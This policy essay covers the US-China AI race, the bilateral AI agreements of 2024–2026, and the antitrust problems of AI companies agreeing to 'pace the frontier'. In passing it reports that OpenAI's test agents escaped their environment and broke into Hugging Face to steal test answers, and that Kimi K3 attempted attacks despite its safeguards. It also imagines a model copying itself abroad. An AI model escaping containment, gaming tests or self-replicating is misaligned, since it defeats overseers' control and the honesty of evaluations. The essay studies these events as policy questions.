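The case for racing assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others. A country can want strong AI companies, and spend a lot on them, without racing in this sense.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." China's AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, is an example of the priorities he and Loke describe.

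Official Chinese statements from 2026 mostly fit that description. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping promised to make AI "safe, secure and controllable", so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University, quotes the speech in *Beyond the AI race* (2026) and contrasts countries that treat AI as a strategic asset with those, like China, that treat it as a global public good. Xi and Xiao were both speaking at least partly to foreigners, and a government racing in secret would probably say the same things.

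China's actions are better evidence. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release. If Beijing believed that such models were bringing it close to world domination, it would hardly let a company post the best one for Americans to download. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. However, a follower gives up less by publishing than a leader would, because the leader already has a better model. If Chinese companies took the lead and the government then told them to stop publishing, I would take that as a sign it had changed its mind.

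The chief executive of China's Alibaba, however, has called AGI the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines* counts Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Moonshot, another Chinese company, built Kimi K3 for long coding tasks and complex reasoning, skills a developer would also want for automating AI research. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim still seems right about the Chinese government, as far as outsiders can tell, but the race between companies now includes Chinese ones.

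### Does racing make a country safer?

A lead in AI has one clear security benefit. In the tests of Kimi K3, American models could fully exploit flaws that the best open-weight model could not. Software companies with access to those models can find and repair such flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but they have little time. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026)).

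A country benefits from a lead in AI by using it for defense, but moving faster also means that other countries get the same capabilities sooner. If American developers reach a dangerous capability a year earlier and their rivals remain seven months behind, those rivals will also have it a year earlier. Some of them will publish models that have it, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

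Racing also gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing answer that safety research needs advanced models to study, and perhaps advanced AI to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some force, but point out that many safety methods are tests for danger. A developer gains little from discovering a danger if competitive pressure keeps it from stopping. Safety also depends on things that better models can't speed up, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival.

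A country that pulls ahead in AI could face a more nervous enemy. If Chinese generals came to believe, even wrongly, that American AI could locate their submarines and mobile missile launchers, they might put their weapons on higher alert or hand some launch decisions to machines. Either change would make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge who is ahead.

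They list being overtaken as the first of three dangers in a race, before war and loss of control. A race has at most one winner, and it might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States get far ahead and then offer China a deal. This plan works only if China does not attack first and later accepts the terms, and if the American government cares about safety once it has won.

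Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race regardless, because they think that case is unrealistic. They argue that a government is less likely to race if it sees its rival hold back. That is plausible but hard to check, since neither the United States nor China has tried holding back. If Washington wrongly assumes that Beijing is racing, it may start a race. It could also lose its lead, which has usually been less than a year, if it wrongly assumes that Beijing is holding back.

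## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had made a statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 and two formal agreements in September 2026. The agreements set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. American officials had also described two informal understandings from November, on "minimum guardrails" and on military AI. The two governments can learn something about each other's intentions by making agreements and seeing what happens next.

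Four questions help in judging each agreement between the United States and China on AI: whether it is specific, whether anyone can check that a country is keeping it, whether keeping it requires either country to give anything up, and whether either country has behaved differently since.

In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, even a state that has already decided to race has a reason to promise restraint, because it wants its rival to hold back. Such a promise is also easy to make, so the rival learns little from it. The rival would learn more from something a racing state would be very reluctant to do, such as letting inspectors into a data center.

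### Nuclear weapons, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), but they seem to have wanted different things from it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing particular risks. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

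On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese account had nearly the same line, and both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government just put the line in its own summary of the meeting, although the law professor Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls it an agreement that Biden and Xi signed.

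The statement is fairly specific, because it concerns a single decision. It doesn't cover an AI system that analyzes radar data to detect incoming missiles, even though a president with minutes to respond might have little choice but to believe its warning. Outsiders can't check whether either country is complying, since both keep the workings of their nuclear command secret.

The commitment did not change official American policy, which had required human control since 2022. There is also no sign that China was planning to let a machine launch its missiles. But American officials had been asking China to make the commitment publicly, and it did so in Lima.

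The promise could become harder to keep if AI made Chinese submarines easier to find. A government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system called Perimeter.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks began in September, alongside trade negotiations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident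 channel* (2026).

On September 24, Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, however, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The White House published the results late on September 25, and China's State Council followed on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

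| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

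The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's State Council evidently hadn't adopted it a day later. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to look for a Chinese text whenever an American official reports what both sides agreed to.

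The dialogue does fairly well on the second question because outsiders can see whether its meetings take place, but it commits the two governments only to talk. The channel is vaguer. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the whole effort, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

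Neither agreement restricts what companies in either country may build. According to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is an unusual use of the competitiveness argument, because a guardrail agreed with Xi would also bind Chinese firms, and so would threaten the American lead only if equal limits hurt the leader more.

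Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" through the dialogue. Such exchanges could be more useful than anything in the September texts, since Americans also benefit when Chinese models are safer.

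### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The term "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, while Xi refers to AI.

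Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought there should be at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement is therefore too vague for either country to keep or break.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the rule from the same interview:

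- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out a thousand drones that choose their own targets. This would break the first version of the rule, because no human is involved when a drone decides whom to attack. It would comply with the third, because a human launched the operation. The second could be read as either allowing or forbidding it.

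The versions differ in how much they would require armies to change. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The United States would have to change that policy under the first version. Hardly any army would have to change anything under the third, since people already order major operations.

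Bessent may have been referring to Xi's remark about human control, or the leaders may have discussed military decisions without either government disclosing it. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments might count the leaders' conversation as the planned session. But neither Xinhua's accounts of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue or any results from one. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

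| Agreement | Specific? | Can anyone check it? | Costly? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Mostly | No | Not so far | Not visibly |
| AI dialogue | Date but no agenda | Yes | No | Talks in September, November unclear |
| Incident channel | No definition of an incident | Mainly the two governments | Only when a country has something to report | No known use |
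| "Minimum guardrails" | No | No | No | Not visibly |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Three versions | No | Depends on the version | Not visibly |

Werbach argues that these results are modest because many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, also have military or intelligence value. Neither country is likely to give those uses up, so the two can only promise not to do things that neither government wanted to do in the first place.

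Such promises sometimes lead to more. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, also without giving up any weapons, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. But that treaty included detailed limits and inspections, which the AI agreements lack.

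### Rivalry in the same weeks

Between the two summits, the US government took several steps against Chinese AI. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites an October 27 notice that listed supply chain and data security risks among the reasons. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent.

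The dispute over chips had also come to involve accusations of spying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the summit over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Bessent said Trump and Xi didn't discuss the matter.

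On November 19, the same day as the "minimum guardrails", Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Supporting minimum guardrails is consistent with opposing robust regulation only if the guardrails are weak.

Bessent wanted American companies to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, but thought the military agreement's rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". I think he is right that the rivalry and the agreement can coexist. A country can keep a rival's software off its computers and still want a warning if one of the rival's models gets out of control. A channel for such warnings makes sense only if both governments can imagine an incident that would be bad for both, which couldn't happen in a strictly zero-sum game.

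But the chip controls have cost American companies sales, while the agreements have required almost no sacrifice. The controls are therefore better evidence of how much Washington is willing to give up, and it is accepting those lost sales to stay ahead of China.

Companies in the two countries kept doing business with each other where they were allowed to. In October 2026, Qualcomm and Huawei agreed to license each other's patents, and Amazon's cloud service began to offer GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. These examples come from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that cooperation is beneficial, but Qualcomm and Amazon could easily deny the reports if they were false.

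### Two Cold War precedents

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a direct link. The link was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so each side wrote in its own language and the other had time to translate carefully. Operators tested the line around the clock.

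The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent planes toward it. American officials used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air, so the Soviets wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s and sometimes collided. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers bumped the American destroyer USS *Walker* twice in two days. In 1972, the two countries promised that their ships would keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at one another. They also promised to exchange information about incidents and review the agreement every year.

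Neither agreement required much trust or limited how many weapons a country could have. Both addressed events that the two governments feared about equally. At sea, each side could also see what the other was doing. If a Soviet ship nearly rammed an American one, the American captain knew, and the US Navy could complain to its Soviet counterpart or respond in kind. Naval officers held the yearly reviews, mostly out of public view, and kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

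Good procedures couldn't prevent a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed.

An AI incident channel could help in a similar way to the hotline. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction in the other for a deliberate attack. She calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, including incident communication and joint exercises.

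The comparison has at least three problems, though. First, AI incidents are harder to see and define than collisions. If an experimental model breaks out of a test environment in Shanghai and engineers stop it an hour later, nobody in Washington will know unless somebody in China tells them. The engineers' own government may not know either, because the incident happened inside a private company. A navy can order its captains to report a collision, but a government would need domestic rules to get reports from AI developers. A channel between governments therefore depends on each government holding its own AI companies accountable.

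The other side also has to believe the message. In 1967, the Soviets could check what the Americans told them by watching where the American planes went. If China reported that an AI agent had attacked an American power grid by accident, the United States would find it hard to tell whether that was true. A country planning a cyberattack might even want such a channel so that it could call the attack a malfunction.

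The United States and China have a poor record with crisis communication. China canceled a round of maritime safety talks in August 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, its defense ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An article for China-US Focus gives similar reasons for doubting the value of an AI hotline.

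In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the maritime talks, which the two militaries resumed in 2024. They think such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some value in them. That may be enough for exchanging information in quiet times. But the 2022 cancellation suggests that Beijing may still withhold communication when it is angry, which is when a hotline is needed.

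Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would deal with some of this. The two countries would use it regularly for technical information, much as operators kept testing the Cold War hotline. It would cover shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, while officials would handle clearly hostile acts by the other government elsewhere. The hardest case remains unsolved, because in the first hours after a cyberattack nobody may know whether the other government was behind it.

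The governments also need people who can act on the messages they receive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process." The channel still lacks a definition of an incident. The two governments could start by supplying one as a short list of events that each would report, such as a model copying itself onto computers in the other country without permission.

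### Agreements among more countries

The United States and China have also endorsed some of the same international declarations on AI. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, both signed a declaration that recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States refused. Both endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026.

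Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

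Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is close to what Kratsios ruled out in September, so American support seems unlikely under Trump.

The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons could show what the United States and China mean by human involvement. On November 21, the day after Bessent's interview, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years to draft a text and left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*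 (2026). If Trump and Xi did agree that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes, their negotiators could propose that wording in Geneva.

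## Can AI companies cooperate on safety without forming a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or cutting production, so that customers pay more or get less. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety would also be limiting competition, and their customers would wait longer for better models. American law treats some agreements between competitors as harmless and others as crimes, and most of what AI developers have done together is clearly the harmless kind.

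### What rivals already do together

Of the ways AI companies can cooperate on safety, sharing warnings requires the least sacrifice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that worried them. A prompt that tricks one company's chatbot into explaining how to make a poison often works on other chatbots. A company that warns its rivals therefore gives up little and gets their warnings in return.

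Testing each other's models is riskier for companies because the results can be embarrassing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up answers, while its own reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, though OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Claude or better. Wired reported around the same time that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but would keep access open for safety testing. The tests covered only models that were already public, so neither company learned much about what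 its rival was building.

On December 5, 2026, the same two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research, but the statement did not announce a pause. A company that keeps a discovery secret gives up scientific credit, and the safeguards may make its models less useful to honest cryptographers.

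Under all of these arrangements, each company is still free to build its next model as fast as it likes. In 2026, some companies proposed giving up that freedom.

### The call to slow down

On July 28, 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

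A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the test answers. The signatories worried more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

Amodei proposed an actual slowdown on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

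1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
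3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with China and others, as far as they can verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the next nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to bring evaluators into OpenAI and said progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be," though nobody said how much slower.

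The political reaction was hostile at first. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump official, had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Sacks wrote that a refusal would show they were really after "regulatory capture". A company that took the dare literally would have to either slow down alone and risk losing its customers, or coordinate with its rivals and risk a lawsuit.

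By the end of the month, though, Trump and AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Reuters reports that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

### A limit on what?

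A company can't obey a limit on AI progress without a way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its "loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is exp(loss). A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

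Each company would adopt a series of limits based on this number and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

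Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. Loss measures only the first stage, so a company that had reached its limit could put all its effort into reinforcement learning and end up with a much more capable model whose official loss had not changed. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

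The objection about reinforcement learning seems serious to me, because the limit could push companies toward training that it can't measure. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, so the disagreement is about what to add.

### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI has paused its model training twice, both times in response to its own accidents. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune reported the second in late September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment again.

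Anthropic has taken two steps that look more like pacing. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help make future ones more capable. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own waiting period could grow.

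The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing down from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks slowing to 85 would have been more accurate.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If there are six more generations of models to go, as Häggström supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within Amodei's range. Even these totals overstate the delay, because a company could continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

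The competitiveness argument also limits how much of a slowdown Amodei is willing to support. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Most estimates put that lead at four to nine months in 2026. By his reasoning, then, American companies can't slow down by a year without falling behind unless China slows down too or export controls lengthen the lead.

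METR has tried to measure the pace inside Anthropic, and its findings suggest the opposite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed. That was in October, before the delay to the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

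Google and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced any comparable delay. Two other companies have accepted short interruptions, but there is no public evidence that the September promises have slowed progress at the frontier as a whole.

### When safety cooperation breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend these agreements as reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether an agreement's benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

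Under the rule of reason, an agreement can be justified only by its benefits to competition. In the 1970s, a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), saying that the society had to take its argument that competition was dangerous to Congress. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

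Shared safety standards can survive antitrust challenges because they may help competition. If every developer runs the same test for dangerous mistakes, customers can compare the results, and each company is still free to pass the test as quickly as it can. But competitors can abuse standards. In 1980, makers of steel conduit (the pipes that protect electrical wiring) recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's annual meeting and vote against allowing plastic conduit, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that their influence on public building codes did not protect them from an antitrust suit.

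Antitrust law has also dealt with agreements to slow down technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. AI developers say they want to delay a danger rather than a safety improvement, but a court would still see competitors agreeing to delay a technology.

Here is roughly how these principles apply to AI developers:

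| What the developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Legal |
| Several jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down | Protected, even if the law would reduce competition |
| Several share information about attacks on their models | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Several agree to run the same safety tests before a release | Rule of reason, moderate risk if the tests exclude rivals |
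| Several agree not to cross a capability limit until they have safeguards | Uncertain |
| Several agree to release no new models for a year | Probably illegal in itself |

OpenAI's proposal belongs in the fifth row. It resembles a safety standard if any company with the required safeguards can go ahead. If the companies decide together whether one of them has qualified, each gets a say over a rival's products, and the proposal looks much more like a cartel. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, is legally safer, though a court could still find that the identical promises came from an agreement.

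Verification makes the legal problem harder. A cartel is unstable when its members can cheat in secret, so cartels try to find out how much each member is producing. Companies that agree to pace AI development also need to know whether their rivals are keeping their word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to disclose how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These numbers could help rivals trust one another, but they could also help them police an illegal agreement. Publishing the numbers or giving them only to independent evaluators would be less suspicious than exchanging them in private.

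### The lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times the loss they can prove.

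The complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. To show that the companies knew the risk, it relies on three statements:

- Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs answer that no such waiver exists.
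- Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.
- The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They hardly need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere wish to protect the public is no defense for a cartel. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, even argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the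 government for regulation.

One weakness I see in the case is that the companies may have agreed only on an opinion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement to act, and parallel statements or behavior are not enough. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" doesn't commit him to do anything. The clearest shared promise was to admit evaluators, which needn't slow anyone down. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because it suggests that the companies had discussed what to do, but it matters whether they discussed test methods or release dates.

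The other weakness in the case is proof of harm. The plaintiffs say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, so they would have to show that Claude or ChatGPT improved more slowly because of an agreement. That will be difficult if METR is right that Anthropic's progress had sped up by October. The case would become stronger if the companies started to keep their promises and progress slowed as a result.

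Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* and other outlets covered the filing in September. No court appears to have ruled publicly as of early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested. Even an unsuccessful suit can deter cooperation, because lawyers tend to be cautious and treble damages for millions of subscribers would be expensive.

### Should the law change?

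Antitrust specialists had worried about this before anyone sued. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could discourage joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources even where they are clearly beneficial. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

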